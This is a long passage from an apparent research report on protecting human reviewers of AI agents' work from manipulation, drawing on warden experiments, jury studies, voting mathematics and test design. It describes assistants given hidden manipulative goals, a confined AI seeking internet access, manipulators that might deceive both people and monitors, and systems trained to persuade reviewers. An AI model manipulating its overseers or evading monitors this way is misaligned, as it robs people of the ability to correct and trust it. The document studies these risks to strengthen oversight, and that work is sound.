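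### A private warning from a second AI

An AI adviser can also monitor the conversation instead of arguing about the answer. *LLM Wardens* (Wachowiak, Blain and colleagues, 2026) tested a "warden", an AI system that reads a person's conversation with another AI and sends the person private notes when it detects possible manipulation. The warden can't block or change the other AI's messages, and the person can ignore its notes.

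The 120 participants, recruited online, each made four decisions with an AI assistant:

- which of two job candidates to hire
- how much access to their files to give a coding agent
- whether to present a bold or a safe business plan to a board
- which of three simulated funds to invest in

In two of the four conversations, the assistant had a hidden goal, such as getting access to the person's entire home folder for a simple website project. Half of the participants had a warden, which ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash, a weaker model than the assistant's Gemini 3 Flash.

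The manipulative assistant obtained its target decision 65.4 percent of the time without a warden and 30.4 percent of the time with one. The warden reduced this rate by 45 percentage points for the investment, 39 for file access and 38 for the business plan. The 19-point reduction for hiring was not significant.

This looks much better than most of the results for general warnings. One reason may be that the warden's notes were specific. In the file conversation, for example, the warden told a participant that access to the whole home folder was unnecessary for a website and put their personal files at risk. The experiment with people can't confirm this explanation, because every note contained both an alarm and advice. In simulations where AI systems replaced the participants, the manipulator's success rate was 23 points lower when the warden explained its concern than when it sent only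 a fixed warning.

The warden also raised false alarms. When the assistant was honest, participants with a warden made the right decision 8.6 percentage points less often. In the hiring task, the warden tended to mistake an ordinary discussion of the candidates' strengths and weaknesses for an attempt to steer the choice. Some of the wrong decisions did little harm, because people who refused an honest request for a folder often offered to send the specific files instead.

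Whether the trade is worthwhile depends on how common manipulation is. If *m* is the share of conversations that are manipulative, and every bad decision does equal harm, the warden helps when

*35.0m > 8.6(1 − m)*

which is true only if *m* is above about 20 percent. If 1 conversation in 100 is manipulative, then in 1,000 conversations the warden prevents between three and four manipulated decisions and spoils about 85 good ones. It would still be worth having for actions that are hard to undo, but for routine requests it could easily do more harm than good.

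The simulations covered 14 situations, including one in which a confined AI system asks its operator for internet access. Wardens reduced the manipulator's success from 34.7 to 12.3 percent, but also reduced honest assistants' success by 14.8 points. Weaker wardens were nearly as effective as strong ones. A warden no more capable than the AI it was protecting held the manipulator's success to 13.5 percent, compared with 10.8 percent for a warden as capable as the manipulator. This result is encouraging for scalable oversight, but the simulated participants followed the warden's advice against manipulators much more closely than people did. Wachowiak and colleagues recommend the simulations for comparing wardens, not for predicting how people will behave.

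The experiment with people has other limits. Nobody made the decisions without an AI assistant, so some of the remaining 30.4 percent may have preferred the worse option anyway. The manipulator's instructions also did not mention the warden, and a system told about it might try to deceive both the person and the warden. Finally, participants could see why the warden was right by comparing the funds' expected returns, whereas a reviewer warned that a claim about the gateway is suspicious would still have to find out whether it is true.

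### When the adviser has the same faults

An adviser adds less protection if it tends to be wrong about the same things as the system it checks. Suppose two AI systems each misjudge 10 percent of code changes. If their mistakes are unrelated, both will be wrong about 1 percent of the changes. If they always make the same mistakes, both will be wrong about 10 percent, and the second system adds nothing. In general, the share that both misjudge is

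*e² + r × e(1 − e)*

where *e* is each system's error rate and *r* is the correlation between their errors. With a correlation of 0.5, both systems will be wrong about 5.5 percent of the changes, more than five times as many as if their errors were unrelated.

Reviewers also find shared mistakes harder to catch, because they take agreement between two systems as evidence that both are right. Debate has this weakness because experimenters usually use the same model for both debaters. If the model wrongly assumes that the mobile app uses the gateway, neither copy is likely to point out the error, even though one is assigned to argue against the change.

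AI advisers may also be biased toward work like their own. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Epoch AI, November 2026) found that models preferred their own output to better human work. An adviser with this bias could recommend an agent's code over a human colleague's safer version, and might do so sincerely and with plausible reasons. The finding is about models judging their own work, so it does not show how far the bias extends to other models from the same company.

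Carro and colleagues found a related problem when groups of AI judges discussed a debate. They gave some judges in each group a true general belief about the topic and others a false one. In groups of seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4, judges in the minority gave up a right answer 16.5 percent of the time and a wrong answer 8.6 percent of the time. In groups of different models, they gave up a right answer 11.1 percent of the time and a wrong one 27.8 percent of the time. Members of the mixed groups also had different invented personal backgrounds, so the choice of models may not explain the whole difference.

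A model can sometimes protect reviewers from manipulation by another copy of itself. In the warden simulations, the strongest wardens, which were the same models as the manipulators, reduced manipulation the most. But those manipulators were following an instruction that the wardens had not received. If a model had learned in training to hide a certain kind of mistake, or had never learned to recognize it, a second copy would probably have the same fault.

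A company could choose an adviser from a different developer, but models trained on similar text may still share misconceptions. It would do better to collect cases that the agent got wrong and count how many the adviser also gets wrong. An adviser that catches 90 percent of all mistakes, but only 30 percent of those the agent believes are correct, is much less useful than its average suggests. Giving the adviser different evidence may also help. An adviser that can run the mobile app may discover that the app bypasses the gateway, even if it began with the same false belief as the agent.

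## Are several reviewers harder to mislead than one?

A company could give the same AI-generated report to several people and follow the majority. Suppose five reviewers each reach the right verdict 70 percent of the time, and their mistakes are unrelated. The chance that at least three of them are right is

*10 × 0.7³ × 0.3² + 5 × 0.7⁴ × 0.3 + 0.7⁵ = 0.84*

The majority does better than any one reviewer because the others usually outvote whoever makes a mistake. But suppose a persuasive, misleading passage in the report lowers each reviewer's chance of being right to 40 percent. The same calculation then gives the majority only a 32 percent chance. Voting cancels mistakes that differ from one reviewer to the next, but this passage makes all five more likely to make the same one. With eleven reviewers, the majority would be right even less often on misleading reports, about 25 percent of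 the time, though it would be right about 92 percent of the time on ordinary ones.

A company could easily miss this problem. If 1 report in 10 contained such a passage, panels of five would judge about 78 percent of all reports correctly, compared with 67 percent for single reviewers. The panels would look like a clear improvement, even though they approved more of the misleading reports.

When an AI system is wrong, a reviewer can realistically be right only about 40 percent of the time. In two versions of an experiment in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), people overrode incorrect AI advice 43.8 and 35.4 percent of the time. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) reports that tutors who saw an AI system's incorrect labels on tutoring examples were wrong 66 percent of the time, and online workers 75.5 percent. People who saw no AI suggestions did significantly better on the same questions. Both experiments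 tested individuals, not groups. If five online workers saw the same incorrect label and their mistakes were otherwise unrelated, the majority would be right only about 10 percent of the time.

### Forbidden evidence in the jury room

Jurors also talk to each other, so those who remember the judge's instruction to disregard something can remind the rest. Devine, Clayton and colleagues (2001), in *Jury Decision Making*, reviewed 206 studies of juries that deliberated. Only four tested how evidence that a judge had excluded during the trial affected juries' verdicts, and the reviewers concluded that the effect was unclear.

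In one of the four, a 1981 experiment, Thompson, Fong and Rosenhan showed 288 students a videotaped trial for a murder during a liquor store robbery. The students voted individually before deliberating in groups of six. Only the forbidden evidence that favored the defense swayed their verdicts. But jurors who had received the prosecution's evidence thought it had influenced them, while those who had received the defense's evidence thought it had not. With 48 juries and three versions of the evidence, the experiment could have detected only a large effect on group verdicts.

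In another of the four, *Direct and Indirect Effects of Inadmissible Evidence* (Carretta and Moreland, 1983), 270 students in six-person juries read about a murder trial. Inadmissible wiretap evidence biased both the jurors' view of the defendant and their behavior in the discussion. According to Devine and colleagues, jurors reminded one another of the judge's instruction more often when the evidence favored the prosecution. Discussion may therefore offer less protection against inadmissible evidence that helps the defense.

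The most encouraging results come from two experiments in *The effect of jury deliberations on jurors' propensity to disregard inadmissible evidence* (London and Nunez, 2000). Inadmissible evidence biased mock jurors less after they deliberated than before. In the first experiment, jurors who had deliberated disregarded incriminating evidence that the judge had excluded to protect the defendant's rights. Individual jurors often resist such rulings, as they did when police had recorded a call without a warrant.

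However, Schaffer (1984), in a thesis on the same question, showed a civil trial to 420 adults in six-person panels and found that deliberation had no consistent effect on verdicts. Each of the seven conditions had only ten panels, so this is weak evidence against a benefit. Studies of pretrial news coverage are more discouraging. Devine and colleagues found that deliberation did not remove the bias from this coverage and sometimes increased it.

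### How a group can enlarge a bias

Kerr, MacCoun and Kramer (1996), in *Bias in Judgment*, found fewer than 30 experiments that compared individuals with groups on the same bias. Groups were sometimes more biased, sometimes less and sometimes about the same. Kerr and his colleagues explained these mixed results with a model of how members lean before the discussion and how the group turns those leanings into a decision. Majority rule describes juries fairly well, since the side with the most votes on the first ballot wins about 90 percent of the time.

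Under majority rule, the effect of a bias depends on how close the case is. Suppose some forbidden information raises the share of individuals who would convict by 10 percentage points. The table shows what happens if each group follows its majority.

| Individuals who would convict, without and with the information | Groups of 5 that convict | Groups of 11 that convict |
|---|---|---|
| 45% → 55% | 41% → 59% | 37% → 63% |
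| 5% → 15% | 0.1% → 2.7% | Almost none → 0.3% |

In the close case, a 10-point bias grows to about 27 points in groups of 11. In the lopsided case, the bias almost disappears because the reviewers it sways are still a minority in nearly every group.

This suggests another explanation for a 1978 experiment by Martin Kaplan and Lynn Miller, in which an obnoxious lawyer hurt his side's case with individual jurors before they deliberated but not after. Kaplan argued that discussion had directed jurors' attention to the evidence. But the evidence strongly favored one side or the other, so majority rule alone could have produced the same result.

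Kerr, Niedermeier and Kaplan (1999), in *Bias in Jurors vs Bias in Juries*, tested the prediction with prejudicial news coverage. Juries were more biased than individual jurors when the case was moderately balanced, and less biased when it was lopsided. A majority vote among people reviewing AI output will therefore probably help least in close cases, where a persuasive explanation can most easily change the result.

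Groups do not always follow the majority, since one person with the right answer to a mathematics problem, for example, may be able to prove it to everyone else. If each of five reviewers had an independent 40 percent chance of finding a flaw, and anyone who found it could convince the others, the group would catch it 1 − 0.6⁵, or 92 percent, of the time. This requires that the others can recognize the flaw once someone points it out, as they could if it made a test fail. A reviewer with only a vague suspicion about a safety report would have a harder time convincing them.

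A wrong answer can also spread through a group if it seems obviously right. Kerr and colleagues describe an experiment on the conjunction error, the mistake of judging two things together to be more likely than one of them alone. Even when three members of a four-person group had avoided the error on their own, the group avoided it only 42 percent of the time.

### Groups choosing between two experts

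Salerno, Bottoms and Peter-Hagene (2017), in *Individual versus group decision making*, tested whether discussion helps people recognize the stronger of two expert arguments. They put 192 students into 32 juries for a trial about whether chemicals at work had caused a man's cancer. The two experts had similar credentials, but one relied on a well-designed study of rats and the other on a study with no control group. Lawyers questioned both experts about surface matters such as credentials and fees. Half of the juries also heard a lawyer point out the flaws in the weaker study.

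Discussion made jurors more accurate when they had heard about the flaws. When they had not, jurors who disliked effortful thinking became slightly less accurate after discussion, though the drop fell just short of statistical significance (*p* = 0.058). The contrast depends on the researchers' statistical model, because average accuracy rose by about the same amount in both groups.

About 80 percent of the jurors' comments on the experts concerned the substance of the testimony, and 14 percent concerned surface cues. Yet only 13 of the 32 juries agreed on the verdict that matched the stronger study. The others chose the opposite verdict or failed to agree within half an hour. A group can therefore discuss mostly substance and still not settle on the better argument.

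Surprisingly, juries that devoted a larger share of their comments to surface cues were more likely to reach the right verdict (*p* = 0.048). Salerno and colleagues suggest that jurors who already favored the stronger study used these cues to persuade others whom the scientific arguments had not convinced. But the researchers did not assign anyone to use surface arguments, so other differences between the juries may explain the result. Relying on such arguments in AI review would also be risky, because they could just as easily help a mistaken reviewer persuade the others.

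### Separate verdicts before discussion

If reviewers record their verdicts before they talk, a company can see how much they disagreed at the start. Jury experiments suggest that even the order of voting matters. Devine and colleagues describe one with evenly split juries, in which some jurors who favored acquittal voted after three others had voted to convict. When the vote came before any discussion, these jurors were five times as likely to switch sides as jurors who voted simultaneously.

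Early discussion may also cause bias. CONCEPT Professional Training's *Predeliberation Juror Discussion Leads to Bias in Jury Deliberation* summarizes a 2018 article in which Norbert Kerr and Jiin Jung found that jurors who discuss the evidence before formal deliberation can systematically bias the verdict. Reviewers who discuss an agent's report while still reading it might bias their conclusions in the same way.

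In the Google DeepMind fact-checking study, the best result came from using the majority of raters' separate verdicts where the AI assistant was unsure. That supports collecting several verdicts, but the study did not test whether reviewers should discuss them afterwards. UK AISI proposes to study letting raters confer, among other measures.

Having reviewers judge separately does not protect them enough if they all read the same misleading passage. If five reviewers each wrongly approve an ordinary bad output 30 percent of the time, and their errors are independent, all five will approve it about 0.2 percent of the time. If a persuasive passage raises each reviewer's rate to 60 percent, all five will approve it about 8 percent of the time, or 32 times as often. Unanimous approval could therefore mean that the output is good or that its presentation misled everyone.

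*JABER* (2026) presents a method for checking data labeled by people and AI systems. The method estimates both whether a label is correct and whether the judges share a bias, and updates these estimates as new judgments arrive. A company could use the same idea to decide when another vote from a similar reviewer would add little.

### Different versions for different reviewers

A company could also show reviewers different versions of the material. Suppose three of the five see a version without the persuasive passage and remain 70 percent accurate, while the other two see the original and are 40 percent accurate. The majority will be right about 66 percent of the time, compared with 32 percent if everyone sees the original. This assumes that the three reviewers don't need anything in the removed passage.

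In *Keep your Bias to Yourself*, Ruva and Guenther (2017) ran a similar test with 648 mock jurors in 126 juries. About a week before watching a murder trial, jurors read news coverage that was negative about the defendant, negative about the victim, or irrelevant. On some juries everyone had read the same kind of coverage, and others mixed readers of two kinds.

Mixing jurors who had read different coverage of a case sometimes reduced their bias. According to CONCEPT Professional Training's *Keep Your Bias to Yourself*, 84 percent of jurors who had read negative coverage of the victim favored acquittal after deliberating with others who had read the same, compared with 64 percent in mixed juries. But when jurors who had read irrelevant coverage deliberated with jurors who had read negative coverage of the defendant, they adopted much of the others' bias. Deliberation also did not correct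 jurors' biased interpretations of the evidence.

These results support giving reviewers different versions, but only if the company counts their separate verdicts before they talk to each other. Otherwise, a reviewer who has read the persuasive passage may repeat its argument to those who have not. The evidence comes from news coverage of a trial, so using this arrangement for AI-generated reports is still a proposal.

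### Confidence and disagreement

UK AISI also proposes giving more weight to confident ratings. This should help if confident reviewers are right more often, but a misleading explanation can make people both wrong and confident. Suppose three reviewers are each 60 percent sure that a code change is unsafe, and two who found its explanation convincing are each 95 percent sure that it is safe. A simple majority vote would reject the change, but adding up the log odds, a standard way to combine independent probabilities, would approve it. In Wen's experiment on long stories, reviewers accepted more wrong answers with complete confidence after the AI system was trained. Weighting reviewers by their past accuracy on similar material would be safer than weighting them by their confidence.

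The company must also decide what to do when reviewers disagree. The table is based on five hypothetical reviewers, each of whom independently approves 60 percent of misleading bad outputs and 70 percent of good ones.

| Approvals required | Misleading bad outputs approved | Good outputs approved |
|---|---|---|
| One reviewer working alone | 60% | 70% |
| 3 of 5 | 68% | 84% |
| 4 of 5 | 34% | 53% |
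| 5 of 5 | 8% | 17% |

Requiring unanimity blocks most of the bad outputs, but also most of the good ones. It blocks fewer good outputs if reviewers are better at recognizing them. If each reviewer approved 90 percent of good outputs, all five would approve 59 percent of them. As with judging before seeing the AI's answer, the drawback is easier to accept for actions that are hard to undo.

A unanimity rule loses much of its value if reviewers must talk until they agree. Devine and colleagues combined results for 164 six-person juries that began with five votes to convict and one to acquit. Of these, 136 convicted, 23 reached no verdict and five acquitted. The lone juror may often have been wrong, but a lone reviewer who had noticed a real flaw would face the same pressure. A company could instead treat any initial vote to reject as a reason to investigate. In the login example, someone would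 test the mobile app if one reviewer had doubts about it, whatever the other four thought of the agent's explanation.

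## How can a review process be tested for resistance to manipulation?

Most of the evidence on protecting reviewers comes from mock trials, quizzes and fact-checking. It can help a company choose promising measures for the people who approve its AI agents' work, but only a test on those people can show whether the measures protect them.

### How far do the courtroom findings carry over?

Mock jury studies are an imperfect guide even to real trials. According to *Mock Juries, Real Trials*, most of these studies involve no deliberation, many use a short written case or video, and the volunteers know that no real defendant will go to prison. Different methods can also produce opposite results. In England and Wales, surveys of real jurors after their trials found that hardly any believed common myths about rape, but a review of mock jury studies found "overwhelming evidence" that jurors believe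 them. Neither result is decisive, because survey respondents may give answers they think are respectable, and almost none of the mock jurors in the quantitative studies deliberated.

The lack of deliberation may matter less than it seems. *Admissibility of Prior Sexual History Evidence* cites research in which at most 15 percent of jurors changed their minds while deliberating. In *Jurors of the Absurd?*, Bornstein and McCabe (2005) say that the choice of volunteers and the realism of the trial have had little effect on results. They are more concerned that mock verdicts have no consequences, because people reason more carefully when they have to justify their decisions to others.

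The courtroom results are probably too pessimistic in some respects when applied to reviewers of AI output. Reviewers usually answer to an employer, and they have more reason than jurors to ignore material they know is unreliable. They can also investigate, which jurors can't. A reviewer who doubts a claim about the login code can run the code. Reviewers can also train for the job and learn from their mistakes, while mock jurors decide only one case.

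In other respects, the mock-trial results overstate how well reviewers would resist manipulation. Jurors told to disregard a confession know exactly what to discount, but a reviewer who has approved a bad change may not know which sentence misled them, or that any did. The persuasion in a mock trial is also relatively weak, because a researcher usually writes a single script. A developer can train an AI system on thousands of reviewers' verdicts, so its wording may already suit the people who read it. Researchers also tend to choose evenly balanced cases, which give jurors an obvious reason to think hard, while most of what a reviewer sees may be harmless.

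Training against reviewers is probably the most serious of these differences. AI systems keep improving, and people's ability to resist them may not improve as fast.

### A test with planted cases

A company could test its reviewers as follows:

1. Collect outputs whose quality it knows. Some are good, and others contain a planted flaw, such as a missing security check.
2. Write two explanations of each output that make the same factual claims, one neutral and one as persuasive as possible.
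3. Randomly assign reviewers to groups. One group sees only neutral explanations, another sees the persuasive ones, and another sees the persuasive ones together with a protection, such as a warning.
4. Report separately how many good and bad outputs each group approves.

Some reviewers see only neutral explanations and serve as a control group, as in a mock jury study. They have to be different people from those who see persuasive explanations, because someone who has noticed a lie in a persuasive explanation may become suspicious of neutral ones too. The test also includes good outputs, to show whether a protection merely makes reviewers reject more of everything.

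The persuasive explanations should be hard to resist. The company could have an AI system write many versions and keep the ones that win the most approval from a separate set of reviewers. The company should then repeat this with the protection in place, since a system that can no longer use confident language may find another way to persuade reviewers. The experiment with AI wardens omitted this step.

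*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) contrasts this kind of testing with a checklist, which might cover whether overseers have received training and have a stop button. A checklist is much cheaper, but a company could tick every box while its overseers approved most of the bad outputs. Testing also has limits, because the results may not carry over from one kind of work to another, and people disagree about the right answer for goals such as fairness.

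In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) ran a test with planted defects. They gave 36 people who knew Python six short programming tasks and an AI coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, failed the automatic checks in two, and passed the checks but contained a silent defect in two. Participants knew that the checks covered only basic functions. One task was to keep a running total of a member's charges, but the agent's code ignored refunds. Rerunning the supplied example would not necessarily reveal this, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the total should then be zero.

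Participants fixed 28 percent of the silent defects in the first round and 51 percent in the second, after seeing their earlier results. Practice may explain some of the improvement. They looked beyond the automatic checks in 65 of 71 attempts, but only 35 attempts produced evidence, from checks aimed at the task's requirements, that could have exposed the defect. In five of those 35, they did not recognize what the evidence meant.

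Participants rated their confidence 4 or 5 out of 5 in 79 percent of the cases where they failed to fix the defect, so asking reviewers how sure they are cannot replace testing them with planted cases. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) had a similar result in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* with a new interface for checking agents' work. People using the interface found errors faster and felt more confident, but their accuracy did not change meaningfully.

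Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment measures only one part of resisting manipulation, how well people find defects, because it did not compare neutral and persuasive explanations.

### Why overall accuracy misleads

Suppose an AI system is right 75 percent of the time. A reviewer who approves everything it produces will also be right 75 percent of the time, while catching no errors. A more careful reviewer who catches 60 percent of the errors but wrongly rejects 25 percent of the correct outputs will be right about 71 percent of the time. Judged by overall accuracy, the careful reviewer is worse than the one who approves everything.

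Any test should therefore report this always-trust baseline, which Recchia's participants failed to beat. The baseline rises as AI systems improve. If a system is right 99 percent of the time, even good reviewers may fall below the baseline. Such reviewers could still be worth having if the errors they catch are much more harmful than the delays they cause.

*Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) gives a real example of what an average can hide. The paper uses ten datasets with more than 41,000 judgments, on matters such as skin cancer and fake videos, to compare two ways of combining people with AI. In the usual arrangement, a person sees the AI's advice and then decides. In the alternative, a person and the AI judge the case separately, and a second person breaks the tie if they disagree.

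The alternative was about 4.5 percentage points more accurate overall, but its whole advantage came from the 77 percent of cases in which the AI was right. When the AI was wrong, the alternative was about 12 points less accurate than the usual arrangement. A clinic that wants as many correct diagnoses as possible might reasonably choose the alternative, but it would be a poor choice for an overseer whose main job is to catch the AI's mistakes.

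### Measuring discrimination with d-prime

The measure *d′* ("d-prime"), which researchers use to judge misinformation training, is the *z*-score of the share of bad outputs that reviewers reject minus the *z*-score of the share of good outputs they reject. A *d′* of zero means that reviewers can't tell good outputs from bad ones.

Suppose reviewers who see neutral explanations reject 70 percent of bad outputs and 10 percent of good ones:

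*d′ = z(0.70) − z(0.10) = 0.52 + 1.28 ≈ 1.8*

If persuasive explanations cut the rejection of bad outputs to 45 percent and have no effect on good ones, the result is

*d′ = z(0.45) − z(0.10) = −0.13 + 1.28 ≈ 1.2*

The table adds two hypothetical warnings.

| What reviewers see | Bad outputs rejected | Good outputs rejected | *d′* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral explanations | 70% | 10% | 1.8 |
| Persuasive explanations | 45% | 10% | 1.2 |
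| Persuasive explanations and warning A | 60% | 11% | 1.5 |
| Persuasive explanations and warning B | 60% | 30% | 0.8 |

Persuasion lowered the rejection rate for bad outputs by 25 points, and each warning restores 15 of those points. But warning B does this by making reviewers reject far more outputs, good and bad alike, and they become worse at telling the two apart than they were without a warning.

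A company should not rely on *d′* alone, because persuasion can also make reviewers more likely to approve any output, good or bad. If reviewers rejected 45 percent of bad outputs and 3 percent of good ones, *d′* would still be about 1.8, but the false acceptance rate would have risen from 30 to 55 percent.

Real values of *d′* can be much lower than those in the table. In the data that Berger and colleagues used, when the AI contradicted people's first answers, they switched to its answer 34 percent of the time if the AI was right and 20 percent of the time if it was wrong. These averages correspond to a *d′* of about 0.4.

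The formula also fails when a reviewer gets everything right, because the *z*-score of 100 percent is infinite. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) gives a common correction, which adds one half to the number of rejections and one to the number of outputs. A reviewer who rejected all eight bad outputs would then score 8.5 out of 9, or 94 percent.

### How many judgments does a test need?

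A small test can easily miss a dangerous effect. Suppose a company wants to detect a rise in the false acceptance rate from 30 to 40 percent. Researchers usually accept a 5 percent risk of a false positive and aim for 80 percent power, meaning an 80 percent chance of detecting the effect if it is real. Each group then needs about

*(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.3 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.6) / (0.4 − 0.3)² ≈ 353*

judgments, where 1.96 and 0.84 are the *z*-scores for that risk and that power. Slightly more cautious formulas give a few more, so roughly 360 is a sensible target. Detecting a rise of only 5 points would take nearly 1,400.

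Only judgments of bad outputs count toward this total, and they have to be independent. If 36 reviewers each judge ten bad outputs, they provide less information than 360 separate people would, because some reviewers are more lenient than others. The usual correction multiplies the total by

*1 + (m − 1) × r*

where *m* is the number of bad outputs per reviewer and *r* is the correlation between judgments by the same reviewer. With ten outputs each and a correlation of 0.1, the company would need about 680 judgments, or 68 reviewers in each group.

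The test would also need many different flaws, because a test with only one or two would mostly measure how hard those flaws are to find. Dissanayake's participants fixed between 8 and 75 percent of the silent defects, depending on the task.

### Rare flaws and fading attention

If 1 percent of outputs are bad, each group would have to judge 36,000 outputs to see 360 bad ones. A laboratory test can use fewer outputs by including a much higher share of bad ones than reviewers normally see, but that may make reviewers look more vigilant than they are at work.

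*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications in which people searched for something, such as a weapon in an X-ray of a bag. When targets were rare, people demanded much stronger evidence before reporting one, a shift of 1.8 standard deviations. Their ability to distinguish targets from non-targets, measured by *d′*, did not change reliably. Professionals did not differ significantly from novices. In some of the studies the paper cites, making targets rare raised the share that people missed from 10 percent to between 30 and 40 percent.

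The average shift may be an overestimate, because smaller studies tended to report larger effects. All the tasks were visual searches, so the effect could be larger or smaller for people reading code or reports.

Demanding stronger evidence is reasonable when bad outputs are rare, unless missing one is very costly. A reviewer should reject an output if the evidence is more typical of bad outputs than of good ones by at least a factor of

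*(share of good outputs / share of bad outputs) × (cost of rejecting a good output / cost of approving a bad one)*

If 1 output in 100 is bad, and approving a bad output does 200 times as much harm as rejecting a good one, the factor is 99/200, or about 0.5. The reviewer should then reject some outputs that are probably good. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* describes over-reliance as using a threshold that is too lenient for the stakes.

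Real weapons are rare in airport baggage, so many countries require a system called Threat Image Projection, which adds fictitious weapons to X-ray images of travelers' bags and tells screeners when they have found one. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) tested whether planted cases help people find real targets. In the first experiment, 102 students searched for a letter T among Ls, and only 10 percent of the ordinary displays contained a T. Adding 50 displays in which Ts were common, with feedback after each, helped students find more of the Ts in the ordinary displays.

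Another experiment, with two kinds of target, suggested that the benefit depends on how often people see planted targets of the same kind. If a company planted only missing security checks, its reviewers might therefore find those but overlook corrupted data. Planting cases may also be no better than using a second reviewer. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that planting cases did not improve detection over having two people examine each image.

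Feedback can also do harm. Caruso and colleagues found that people who were told the right answer after every item became even more reluctant to report rare targets, perhaps because nearly every message confirmed that there had been nothing to find.

A reviewer who has just seen an AI system fail may not stay alert for long. Dissanayake's participants fixed 12 of the 24 silent defects that came right after a task in which the agent's code had visibly failed. When they had completed one correct task in between, they fixed only 1 of 11. Those 11 attempts came from six people, so the result is only suggestive. Still, a test that mixed many obvious failures with the subtle ones could keep reviewers unusually alert.

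### How developers review agents' work in practice

For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers about how they oversee software agents. The developers began overseeing an agent before it wrote any code, by setting limits on what it could do, drafting plans with it and dividing large tasks into small ones. They rarely watched it work and relied mostly on reviewing what it produced.

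Many of the developers did not read all of the finished code. They relied on the agent's plan and passing tests, and skimmed the rest. Some also trusted the agent most on the subjects they knew least about. One had shipped a feature in Go, a programming language they had not known a month earlier, and said, "I reviewed every line and they looked legit."

Some developers were stricter, especially with code that had to fit into a larger system. One read and approved every line of such code, while another was happy to let the agent "run wild" on a prototype. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) also found that software practitioners' oversight varied with risk, trust and time pressure, and that several skipped the reasoning agents displayed or gave up reading it.

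The interviews can't show how many faults reviewers miss because of these habits. Twelve of the 17 developers worked at the same company as the researchers, and all 17 gave their interviews in the summer of 2025, when agents were less capable. The developers also mostly gave agents small tasks. Reviewers of longer tasks would have more to read and would probably be more tempted to skim.

A laboratory test that gives people one finished output and one explanation would miss much of what can mislead a developer reviewing an agent's code. A developer who helped write the plan may share its mistaken assumptions, and so be easier to mislead than a stranger. The most persuasive part of a submission may be the tests it has passed. And when an agent corrects one fault, the developer has to review the code again in case the correction changed something else, and may be less attentive by then.

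A more realistic test would plant cases in reviewers' ordinary work, along with the plans and test results they normally see. Software would have to stop a planted change from going live if someone approved it. In the login example, the plan could include keeping the security check for the mobile app while the code removed it, and every test could still pass because none of them covered the app. The company would then find out whether its reviewers compare the code with the plan.
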